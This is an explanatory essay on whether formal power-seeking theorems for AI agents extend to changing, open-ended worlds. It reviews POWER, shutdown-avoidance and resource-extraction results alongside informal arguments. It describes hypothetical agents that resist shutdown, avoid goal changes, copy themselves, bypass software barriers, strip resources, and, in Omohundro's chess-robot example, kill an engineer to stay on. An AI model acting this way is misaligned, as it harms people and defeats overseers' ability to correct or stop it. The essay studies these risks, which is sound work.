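# Do power-seeking theorems apply to changing, open-ended worlds that contain the agent itself?

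## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what they assume about the world

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful. Whether an agent wants to prove a conjecture, run a factory or cure a disease, it can't do so after someone has switched it off, and more money, computers and time would usually help. Stephen Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording in 2012. In Bostrom's version, having certain things makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The thesis matters to AI safety because it suggests that a system built for a harmless purpose might still resist shutdown or take resources that people need.

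Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's wording conflates a claim about what would help achieve a goal with a claim about what agents will do. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. The theorems describe an idealised agent that perfectly maximises one goal. For that agent the two claims coincide, because it does whatever best serves the goal.

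The case for instrumental convergence was mostly informal until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) gave the first general proofs about what optimal behaviour tends to look like across goals. A power-seeking theorem, in this sense, is a proved statement that under given assumptions most goals favour actions that leave the agent able to achieve more. Thorstad notes that most later theorems build on the same model, so its assumptions matter a good deal. The model describes a small world with fixed rules and a single agent who stands outside it. No theorem yet settles whether the conclusion holds in a world that changes and contains other agents and the agent's own hardware.

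### The model: states, goals and POWER

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. An MDP has finite sets of states S and actions A, and a transition function T. For each state s and action a, T(s, a) gives the probability of every possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

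A goal is a reward function r, which assigns a number r(s) to each state. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal, so they can ask how many goals favour a given action. Turner explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if goals can score whole histories of actions and observations instead of states, then in deterministic worlds just as many goals favour one action as another, and the convergence disappears. The convergence returns strongly if goals can score only observations.

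The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much the future counts. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. Write V(s, γ, r) for the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can collect starting from s:

V(s, γ, r) = max over policies of E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

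A policy that reaches this maximum from every state is optimal for r.

A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, because every action there leads back to it. Modellers often use one to represent shutdown. A 1-cycle is a weaker notion: a state where at least one action lets the agent stay. Every terminal state is a 1-cycle, but an agent in an ordinary 1-cycle can usually leave.

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages the best attainable value over a probability distribution of reward functions, with two corrections:

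POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V(s, γ, r) − r(s) ], where the average runs over r.

Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights on all future steps add up to one, which keeps the sum from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and puts POWER on the same scale as a single reward. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent could secure from the next step onward if it acted optimally for whichever goal it turned out to have.

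### A worked example with two rooms and an off switch

The main example in the 2021 paper has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a left-hand room, a right-hand room, or a terminal shutdown state, and it cannot return to the start from either room. Each room has a doorway and two inner states, labelled here L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either inner state or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay only in L1 and must leave L2 on the step after it arrives.

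If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, short calculations give the POWER of three of these states.

In the shutdown state, the agent receives the same reward forever. After the two corrections, only that reward remains, and its average is 1/2.

From R1, the agent can compare the rewards of R1 and R2 and spend every later step in the better one. It therefore gets the larger of two independent draws, which averages 2/3.

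From L1 it has two plans worth considering. It can stay, which is worth r(L1) per step. Or it can shuttle, visiting L2 on the first, third and fifth steps and L1 in between, and after normalising that is worth (r(L2) + γ r(L1))/(1 + γ). Shuttling wins exactly when L2 has the higher reward, so one expression covers both plans:

( max(r(L1), r(L2)) + γ r(L1) ) / (1 + γ).

Its average is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 this comes to 1.1167/1.9, or about 0.59.

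| State | Best the agent can do from there | POWER | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Remain there | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| L1, left-hand room | Stay in L1, or shuttle between L1 and L2 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| R1, right-hand room | Settle in the better of R1 and R2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The ranking fits the intuition that the right-hand room offers a little more than the left and that both offer more than shutdown. The gap between the rooms depends on γ. When γ is close to 0, the two rooms are nearly equal for the agent, because it can reach L2 on the next step and having to leave afterward hardly affects its discounted reward.

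### Why most goals favour the larger set of options

The numbers above assume uniform, independent rewards. Other distributions give different numbers, and one that puts all its weight on goals that reward shutdown gives the shutdown state the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a claim that does not depend on one choice of distribution, so they started from any goal, or any distribution over goals, swapped its rewards among the states, and counted the outcomes.

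Take a reward function r and form every reassignment of its values to the states. "Most goals" favour right over left when

(number of reassignments that strictly favour right) ≥ (number that strictly favour left),

and when this holds whichever r one began with. Reassignments that leave the agent indifferent count for neither side, so at least half of all reassignments make right at least as good as left.

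The proof pairs goals by swapping the reward of L1 with that of R1, and the reward of L2 with that of R2. For example, one goal might give rewards of 0.9 for L1, 0.4 for L2, 0.6 for R1 and 0.2 for R2. An agent could get 0.9 per step in L1 but only 0.6 in R1, so the left is better under this goal. After the swap, R1 gives 0.9 and L1 gives 0.6, so the right is better.

The swap turns every goal that strictly favours the left-hand room into one that strictly favours the right. Each course of events available on the left has a counterpart on the right, and the swap exchanges their values. The right is then worth at least what the left was worth before, and the left is worth at most what the right was worth before. Since the left was worth more before the swap, the right is worth more after it. Performing the swap twice restores the original goal, so two different left-favouring goals can never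 become the same right-favouring one. There are therefore at least as many right-favouring goals as left-favouring ones.

Any surplus arises because the pairing does not work in reverse. If R2 has a reward of 1, L1 has 0.6, and L2 and R1 have 0, the right is better by 1 to 0.6. After the swap, L2 has the reward of 1 and R1 has 0.6. The agent cannot rest at L2, and at γ = 0.9 shuttling in and out of it yields only about 0.53 per step, so the right is still better.

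"At least half" can mean exactly half. One example is the family of eight goals that each give one state a reward of 1 and the other seven nothing. Under discounting, three of these goals strictly favour going left at the start (those that reward the left doorway, L1 or L2) and three strictly favour going right, so the family meets the theorem's minimum exactly. The majority can also be larger. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of an agent that chooses between a box with one playing card and a box with two, and takes the card it values most. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three cards in six ways, and in four of them the agent goes to the box with two cards. Two different swaps of these values each turn a preference for the single card into a preference for the larger box. The thesis shows that more such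 swaps guarantee a larger majority.

### The two main results and the corollary on shutdown

The first main result generalises the comparison of the rooms. For any policy one can record how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted; Turner and colleagues call this record a visit distribution, and they treat the set of achievable visit distributions as the agent's options. Suppose that at some state the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action a′, where a copy means that some exchange of states in pairs turns the second set into part of the first. Then two things follow, at every discount rate:

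1. For most goals, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, provided the agent cannot return to the fork after taking a′.
2. For most goals, a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, provided the agent can enter the two regions beyond the fork only by choosing a or a′ there.

The conclusions about POWER and optimality are separate because an action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In a small environment in the 2021 paper, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but with uniform rewards the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Spending a step on an upgrade that adds the last spot would slightly increase the person's power, but it would waste time for nearly every destination.

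The second result concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, the limiting case γ = 1. Only the state such an agent finally settles in, or the cycle of states it ends up repeating, affects this average. If one set of final cycles contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining cycles that could be optimal, then for most goals the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Turner and colleagues regard this theorem as the more widely applicable one, because two regions need to match only in where they finally lead, and the routes inside them can differ.

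The corollary on shutdown follows from it. If an agent can reach a given 1-cycle and at least one other, then under most goals an average-reward agent is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as in the given one. If it can reach two others, the reverse claim is false. For an ordinary 1-cycle, this is a modest result. For example, a robot tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, though it may pass through. But an agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so it must avoid that state altogether to end up elsewhere. In the eight-state example with a single rewarded state, one goal makes shutdown strictly best for an average-reward agent, four make it strictly worse than continuing, and three leave the agent indifferent.

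Pac-Man is a larger example of the same result. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules, discard its score, and treat each "game over" screen, which shows the final configuration, as a terminal state. Being eaten immediately leads to one such screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings and cycles reachable. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the real score.

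The theorems are about how many goals make power-seeking optimal. They do not exclude goals that favour shutdown, and such goals are easy to write down. They also do not show which goals designers or training will produce, because the count gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that when γ is near 1, optimal agents also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

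### What the proofs take for granted about the environment

Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of situations as well as goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results depending on substantial assumptions about the environment can therefore give it only limited support. Some restrictions in the 2021 paper are fairly technical: exact symmetries are scarce, irregular randomness can break them, the agent must observe the whole state, and the proofs don't cover infinite sets of states. Four others concern the kind of world the agent acts in. If the world violates one of these, the proof no longer applies, though the conclusion could still be true.

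**The theorems assume that the environment's dynamics never change.** Under the transition function T, the same action in the same state has the same probabilities today and after a million steps. The swap argument depends on this, because the right-hand room has to contain a copy of the left-hand one for as long as the agent cares about. If the passage between R1 and R2 might close one day, the comparison needs redoing. Changes on a known timetable can be handled by adding a clock to the description of the state, but unforeseen changes are harder to handle. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list seasons, ageing hardware, market shifts and new regulations among the things that alter a reinforcement-learning system's environment after deployment in the real world. The system's own behaviour also alters its environment. For example, a recommender that keeps suggesting certain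 content changes what its users like.

**The theorems assume a finite list of states, known in advance.** Rewards are reassigned by reshuffling them over the list S, and "at least half" means at least half of those reshufflings, so the claim is undefined without the list. Optimal policies can also exploit any state or action on the list, including those no real agent would discover. An appendix to the 2021 paper describes a state with an astronomical number of actions. Two of these lead to two special endings, and all the rest lead to a third. Formally, this state has more POWER than a neighbour with two endings that are easy to reach. But an agent that learns by trial and error would do better with the neighbour, because it will never find the two special actions.

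Real environments have no such list. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that an agent in the real world never returns to a state it has already visited. They also appeal to the "big world hypothesis" that the world is far richer than anything an agent inside it can represent. New kinds of situations also keep arising. Behdin and colleagues give the example of Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handled over 400 million requests a day and kept encountering code patterns absent from its training data.

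**The theorems assume that no other agent learns.** An MDP can represent other agents only as part of its transition function T. An opponent who plays each move with a fixed probability fits easily into T, but one who studies the agent and adjusts is harder to fit. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that, from any one participant's point of view, the environment changes while that participant learns, because the others are learning too.

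Adding the other agents' memories and learning rules to the state would partly repair this, because it would capture how they respond to what the agent has done. But people and other AI systems also respond to what they expect the agent to do later. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the others form beliefs about the agent in order to predict it, and that two systems built from the same base model may predict each other rather well. A rival of this kind reacts to the agent's policy itself, which T can't represent because the next state in an MDP depends only on the present state and action.

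The 2021 model places the agent outside its environment and gives it a goal that nobody can alter. The transition function does not act on the agent's program. The agent picks the best of all policies and follows it forever under the same r. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller and can hold the entire game in mind. It contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, so events can damage or rewrite her. Demski and Garrabrant argue that it is not even clear what choosing the best action means for Emmy, since her choice is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about.

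Every deployed AI system is in Emmy's position. It runs on hardware that fails and that other people own, and its overseers can retrain it. Behdin and colleagues describe how operators revise a system's reward as their priorities, safety constraints or legal duties change. In the eight-state example, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, but no action or event leads to a state where it keeps running with a different reward function.

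## The view that the results carry over to the real world

A proof about small, fixed worlds can still be a good guide to larger ones if the reason it works is present there too. Turner and colleagues took roughly this view of their own theorems in 2021. They acknowledged that the proofs cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs and do not show that a superintelligent AI would seek power, but they expected the key conclusions to generalise. Besides their conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, they suggested that more complex environments probably strengthen the incentive to seek power. (Turner has since become more doubtful about what such theorems reveal about trained systems.)

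The conjecture about complexity comes from the swap argument. In a rich world, an agent that stays on can bring about far more endings than one that shuts down, so each goal that favours shutdown should have many counterparts that favour survival. Turner and colleagues also noted that many of the simulated worlds used in reinforcement learning have the repetitive structure that the swap argument requires. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its possible resting places fall into three matching sets, one per room.

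The conjecture about resources had less support. Turner and colleagues extrapolated it from their result on shutdown, and wrote in the same paper that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

Three other works considerably strengthen the 2021 paper's case for generality. They cover agents that are not optimal, goals narrowed by training, and resources that an agent can carry from one place to another.

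### Retargetability instead of optimality

Real AI systems rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument still applies to such systems, as long as changing a system's settings can redirect its decisions.

Let θ stand for the settings of a decision process, such as a list of numbers giving the value of each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the process brings about an outcome in A when its settings are θ. The process is retargetable from A to B if some swap φ of the values in θ reverses every preference for A:

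whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), it is also true that p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

The process is n-fold retargetable if n different swaps each turn every setting that favours A into an allowed setting that favours B, and no two different swaps ever produce the same setting. Each setting that favours A then corresponds to n separate settings that favour B, so the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. B is therefore at least as likely as A under at least n/(n + 1) of the reshufflings of any θ.

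Turner and Tadepalli use an example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. In the example, a designer rewards an agent for the items it holds after a fixed number of steps, with a separate weight for each kind of item. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing.

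If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the agent finishes with the single item that has the highest weight, there are 24 ways to assign the weights to the four items. In six of them the key has the weight 4, so the agent stays. Swapping the key's weight with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet makes the agent leave, and these three swaps turn the six assignments into 18 different ones. The agent therefore leaves in 18 of the 24 cases, or three-quarters. The theorem shows that for any set of weights, at least three-quarters of the reshufflings make leaving at least as likely as staying. Letting the agent carry several items at once only adds to what it can achieve by leaving.

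This kind of bound holds even if the agent doesn't pick the best outcome. The agent can pick the worst, sample a few outcomes and take the best of those, choose at random among all outcomes above some threshold, or merely favour better outcomes over worse ones. The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected values of the available options, but not an agent that does the same thing whatever its settings.

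A training method can also be treated as the decision process, with the reward function as its settings. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, is not retargetable because it explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of item weights will make it fetch a sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 method that explores far better, probably is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more capable methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable ones will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. They thought the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect only because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

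Most of these changes concern the agent rather than the environment. The agent no longer has to observe the whole state, since the designer can attach rewards to what appears on the screen. The theorem doesn't require a finite world either, although Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to infinite worlds that the agent only partly observes. It still requires a fixed list of items to reshuffle. In the game, the rules never change, no other agent learns, and nothing can alter the agent's program.

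The result also depends on what the agent's settings assign value to, as well as on how many outcomes are available. Suppose the agent will die unless its first move is to climb down a ladder. If the settings score final outcomes, most of them lead the agent to take the ladder. If they score the five possible moves directly, four-fifths lead it to make another move and die. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over moves as less worrying but also less useful to a designer.

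A more complex world strengthens the incentive to survive only if the agent can also reliably bring about the extra outcomes. Suppose that shutdown leads to one certain outcome, while staying on leads to a coin flip between two others. Two of the three outcomes are worth 1 and the third is worth 0. In two of the three possible arrangements of these values, shutdown is worth 1 and the coin flip only 1/2 on average, so most reshufflings of this goal favour shutdown.

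### Goals that fit the training data

The 2021 theorems count every reshuffling of a goal, however odd. But developers train a system until it behaves well, which rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether avoiding shutdown would still be typical of the goals that remain.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. These reward functions can be quite varied. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that headed there might have been seeking either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the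 coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Now put the trained agent in a state that it never visited in training and from which it cannot reach any familiar state. One action leads to shutdown and the others let it carry on. Krakovna and Kramar argue that the training data say nothing about rewards in this new region, so one can reshuffle them and still have a training-compatible goal. (This is safest if the agent could not have reached the region from its training states. Otherwise a large enough reward there might have changed what was optimal in training.)

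In their model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. Let V be the discounted number of visits that the agent can make to one such state. If shutdown is optimal, then

r(shutdown) ≥ V × r(state).

When V is greater than 1, shutdown must have the higher reward of the two, and swapping their rewards makes avoiding shutdown better. If n states have a V above 1, there are n such swaps, so avoiding shutdown is at least as good as accepting it for at least n/(n + 1) of the reshufflings.

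The condition on V is easy to meet when the agent cares about the future. If the agent can stay in a state indefinitely, and that state is one step away, V is 10 at γ = 0.9. V remains above 1 for such states up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. Nine such states are enough to bring the guaranteed share to nine-tenths.

Some of this strength comes from how the model treats rewards. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative. If every state, including shutdown, gave a reward of −1 on each visit, the agent would do best to shut down immediately and receive the penalty only once. It also matters that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In the 2021 model, an agent in the shutdown state keeps receiving that state's reward forever, which makes it harder for a distant state's reward to outweigh it. At γ = 0.9, a state 22 steps away has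 only about 11% of the weight of a state one step away, so shutdown may remain the better choice even if the two states swap rewards.

Krakovna and Kramar list most of these simplifications themselves, along with the assumption that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Their result relaxes one restriction on the environment by letting the agent act in situations it has not met before. But these situations are new only to the agent, because the modeller's finite list of states included them from the start, with fixed transition probabilities and no other agents. The proof also has the agent choose optimally in a region it has never visited, which assumes that it already knows how that region works.

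### Stripping a region the agent does not care about

The conjecture about resources needs a model in which an agent can take something from one place and use it in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built one in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, five years before the first power-seeking theorems. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent allocates a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources in a region determine what the agent can do there. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility is a sum in which each region contributes an amount that depends on its final state. "Resources" can represent energy, matter, technology, or the means to travel to new regions.

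Their argument considers a single agent rather than counting goals. The agent is indifferent to some region, meaning that the region's state doesn't affect the agent's utility. Suppose that some scheme in this region gives back all the resources it uses and yields extra ones, and that the extra resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region, because any strategy that leaves them there gets a worse result. If the extra resources are useless, some optimal strategy still extracts them, since the agent loses nothing by doing so.

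Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy environment called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, while flipping a bit in either direction uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

For example, suppose that region G contains three 0s and region H contains three 1s, and that the agent cares only about G. Using G alone, it can burn one bit and use the energy to flip another, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits in H, it can flip all three in G and score 3. No other strategy does as well, so the agent destroys everything in H.

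An agent that gives some weight to H may still burn its bits for resources. Suppose each 1 left in H adds w to the agent's utility, and each 1 in G adds one point. The best strategy then burns all three bits in H if w is below 1/2, one of them if w is between 1/2 and 1, and none if w is above 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that the agent still extracts resources from a region if the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to its utility. A high w would prevent the burning, but if people lived in H and wanted some of its bits to be 0, the agent would try to flip those bits to 1.

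In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more resources than taking would. Abundance elsewhere does not protect a region, because the agent can strip both places. These results weaken two common reasons for optimism among critics, that advanced AI systems would trade with people or would leave them alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. The agent will leave a region alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought this unlikely for Earth, where each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on the order of 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

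Of the three results, this one is closest to the 2021 conjecture about resources, and it needs no symmetry between regions. But all its sets are finite and its rules are fixed. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Other agents can appear only as part of a region, and only if the agent can predict how that region will respond to its actions. People who resist, hide resources or retaliate could make stripping a region take too many resources, and we cannot tell from the theorem whether they would. The agent is outside every region, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares found unsatisfactory. They could represent its death only with a special rule under which it loses all its useful actions once certain regions enter certain states.

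### When the optimal action gives up power

In the teleporter example, the upgrade adds POWER but is rarely worth getting. A car on a one-way street with five parking places gives a starker example. At each of the first four places, the car can stay or drive on to the next, but it can never go back. The fifth is a scrapyard that it can never leave, which represents shutdown. The driver maximises average reward over an unlimited future, and the rewards of the five places are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

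| Current place | POWER | Share of goals that favour driving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (scrapyard) | 1/2 | – |

The driver's POWER falls with every move because each move leaves one fewer place to choose from. Staying at the first place is best only if it has the highest reward of the five, which is true for one goal in five. For the other four-fifths of goals, driving on is best even though it reduces POWER.

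Turner and colleagues reply that their theorems connect POWER with optimal action only at a proper fork, where the two choices lead to entirely separate sets of final states or cycles. The first parking place is not a proper fork, because a driver who stays there for now can still reach every place further on. The choice of whether to shut down is a proper fork, since shutdown leads nowhere else. The result about shutdown therefore holds on the street as well, where the car goes to the scrapyard under one goal in five and stops earlier under the other four. Turner and colleagues think that proper forks are reasonably common wherever some actions are irreversible.

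This defends the theorems well but narrows what they predict. They give much stronger support to the claim that most goals favour avoiding shutdown than to the claim that most goals favour whichever action leads to more POWER. Much ordinary work, like the street, requires an agent to give up options to get a result. A builder who pours a foundation can no longer put a different building on the site.

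*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends a version of instrumental convergence but adds that in many situations, no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. In those situations, knowing that power is useful doesn't help to predict what the agent will do. The paper argues that the thesis is more likely to be predictive when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

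## The view that informal arguments are enough, and what those arguments assume

The basic drives argument, the informal case for instrumental convergence, predates the theorems. It holds that almost any capable system with a goal will try to survive, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged. The argument doesn't require a list of states or fixed transition probabilities. If it is sound, the narrowness of the theorems matters less, because the conclusion about real AI systems has support without them.

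### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) used "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". The usual illustration is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) worked out what a rational and very capable robot of this kind would do.

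The chess robot would protect itself, since it couldn't win more games if it were unplugged. If it expected an engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it would have reason to kill the engineer, and its chess goal would give it no reason not to. It would also keep backups in several places, guard its computers against intruders, perhaps copy itself, and usually resist changes to its goal.

The chess-playing agent would acquire resources, because computing power would help it calculate and money would buy chess books and tutors. Getting them early would let it use them for longer and keep others from using them. This gives it a reason to explore, eventually in space. If other agents already hold the resources, it could trade for them or steal them.

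It would use its resources efficiently. If another hour of computing improves its endgames more than its openings, it should shift hours from openings to endgames until the two gains are equal.

The robot would also improve itself. A better search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game. But a botched change to its own program could alter its goal and spoil everything it did afterward, so it should study its design closely before changing it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) predicted that software barriers would not stop such a system from modifying itself. It would treat them as a problem to solve, for example by building a second system to run the computations it could not run itself.

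### Bostrom's five aims and Carlsmith's shortcut

Bostrom (2012) made the argument more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will*. He named five intermediate aims that should help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and for each he gave a reason and described circumstances in which that reason weakens.

| Intermediate aim | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
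| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with the same goal will keep pursuing it | Others will make deals only with an agent that changes its goal |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good advice is available, or learning costs too much |
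| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent values | Developing or adopting it costs more than it returns |
| Resources | Matter, energy and time can serve almost any goal | The agent lacks cheap ways to get or use them, or rivals hold them already |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that needs less intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

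Bostrom also avoided the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return serves many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. The thesis predicts only the intermediate aims, and a very intelligent agent might pursue them in ways that no human has thought of.

In earlier work, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a shorter argument, that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition. If "power" means the ability to achieve many different things, having more of it is almost certain to help. Carlsmith limited the claim to systems that plan using a good model of the world, and treated it as an empirical generalisation that may have exceptions. But we can't work out from the definition alone what counts as power in a given situation, or whether getting it is worth the effort.

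### Why a theorem may seem unnecessary

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, found the reasoning simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. An agent whose goal is to play good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. The same argument applies to almost any simple goal, except "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off. Omohundro also applied it to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria, none of which operate in a small world with fixed rules.

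The main reason for doing without a theorem is that the informal argument is more general. The basic drives argument covers situations of any kind, not only finite MDPs, and it relies on broad facts, such as that most projects take time and use energy. These facts remain true when the environment changes or a new competitor arrives. A single odd goal or situation doesn't refute the argument, because it claims to hold only across a wide range of them. But the argument is hard to test, because nobody has specified how wide that range is.

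Moral philosophers reason in much the same way. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* compares Bostrom's thesis with John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which people have reason to want whatever else they want from life. On a common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. These arguments lead to cooperation, while Bostrom's leads to an agent that might take everything. Much of the difference arises because Kant's agents need one another, whereas Bostrom's most alarming examples concern a superintelligence without serious rivals.

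Human history seems to supply evidence too. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, remark that it contains vivid examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity. Most people do not try to conquer anything, but Carlsmith argued that this is because they lack easy opportunities. Most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, though few will devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company.

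Human behaviour can't easily show how far an agent would go to acquire resources if it valued them only as a means. Humans evolved under pressures that favoured survival and status, and many people value these things for their own sake. Bostrom notes that people accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, such as gaining friends and influence.

Omohundro thought informal reasoning left some questions open. In the 2016 post, he called for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems and welcomed Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model as a start.

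### The argument for acquiring resources, written out

Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument about resources in three lines. An agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. So almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is about reasons. A prediction of what the system will do needs more premises:

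1. The goal concerns outcomes in the wider world.
2. However much the system has achieved, more resources would help it achieve the goal better.
3. The system behaves as a single, consistent maximiser of this goal.
4. Some way of getting more resources is worth its cost in time and risk, and serves the goal better than anything else the system could do.
5. The system can find this plan and carry it out.
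6. A system that can find and carry out the plan that best serves its goal will do so.

Therefore, the system will acquire more resources.

A general conclusion requires all six premises to hold together across many goals and situations. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 26%. They are probably not independent, since a more capable system would likely be better at both finding plans and limiting their drawbacks. Still, the plausibility of each premise alone is a poor guide to the strength of the whole argument.

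### Goals about the wider world that are never satisfied

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. An ordinary chess program compares board positions. Pulling the plug is not a move in chess, so the program cannot count it as a loss. Omohundro's robot is different because its goal covers all the games it will ever play, and those games depend on electricity and on what engineers do.

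The exact wording of the goal matters a lot here. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined that the robot keeps a counter of its wins. If its goal is to make the counter as large as possible, it can increase the number directly and never play again. Omohundro thought a goal about real games would avoid this.

An open world makes the premise about outside outcomes more plausible, because useful work there concerns things beyond the program. Carlsmith's examples are helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. But many other tasks end quickly. A system that has ten minutes to finish code may have no time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about an unlimited future, though training might produce them by accident. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini add that instrumental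 convergence could be true of most possible goals and still be irrelevant if the goals of real AI systems are unusual.

Even an agent with a modest, finite goal could keep using resources after achieving it. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as no alternative has higher expected utility.

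Whether the agent keeps checking forever depends on the small drawbacks of each check. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that its paperclips are faulty, and each check finds and repairs 99% of any remaining faults. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.99 percentage points, and the second by only 0.0099. If each check carries a 0.1% risk of ruining the batch, the agent should check once and stop. The drawback has to affect the paperclips, because the agent values nothing else and wouldn't mind using a planet's electricity on checks.

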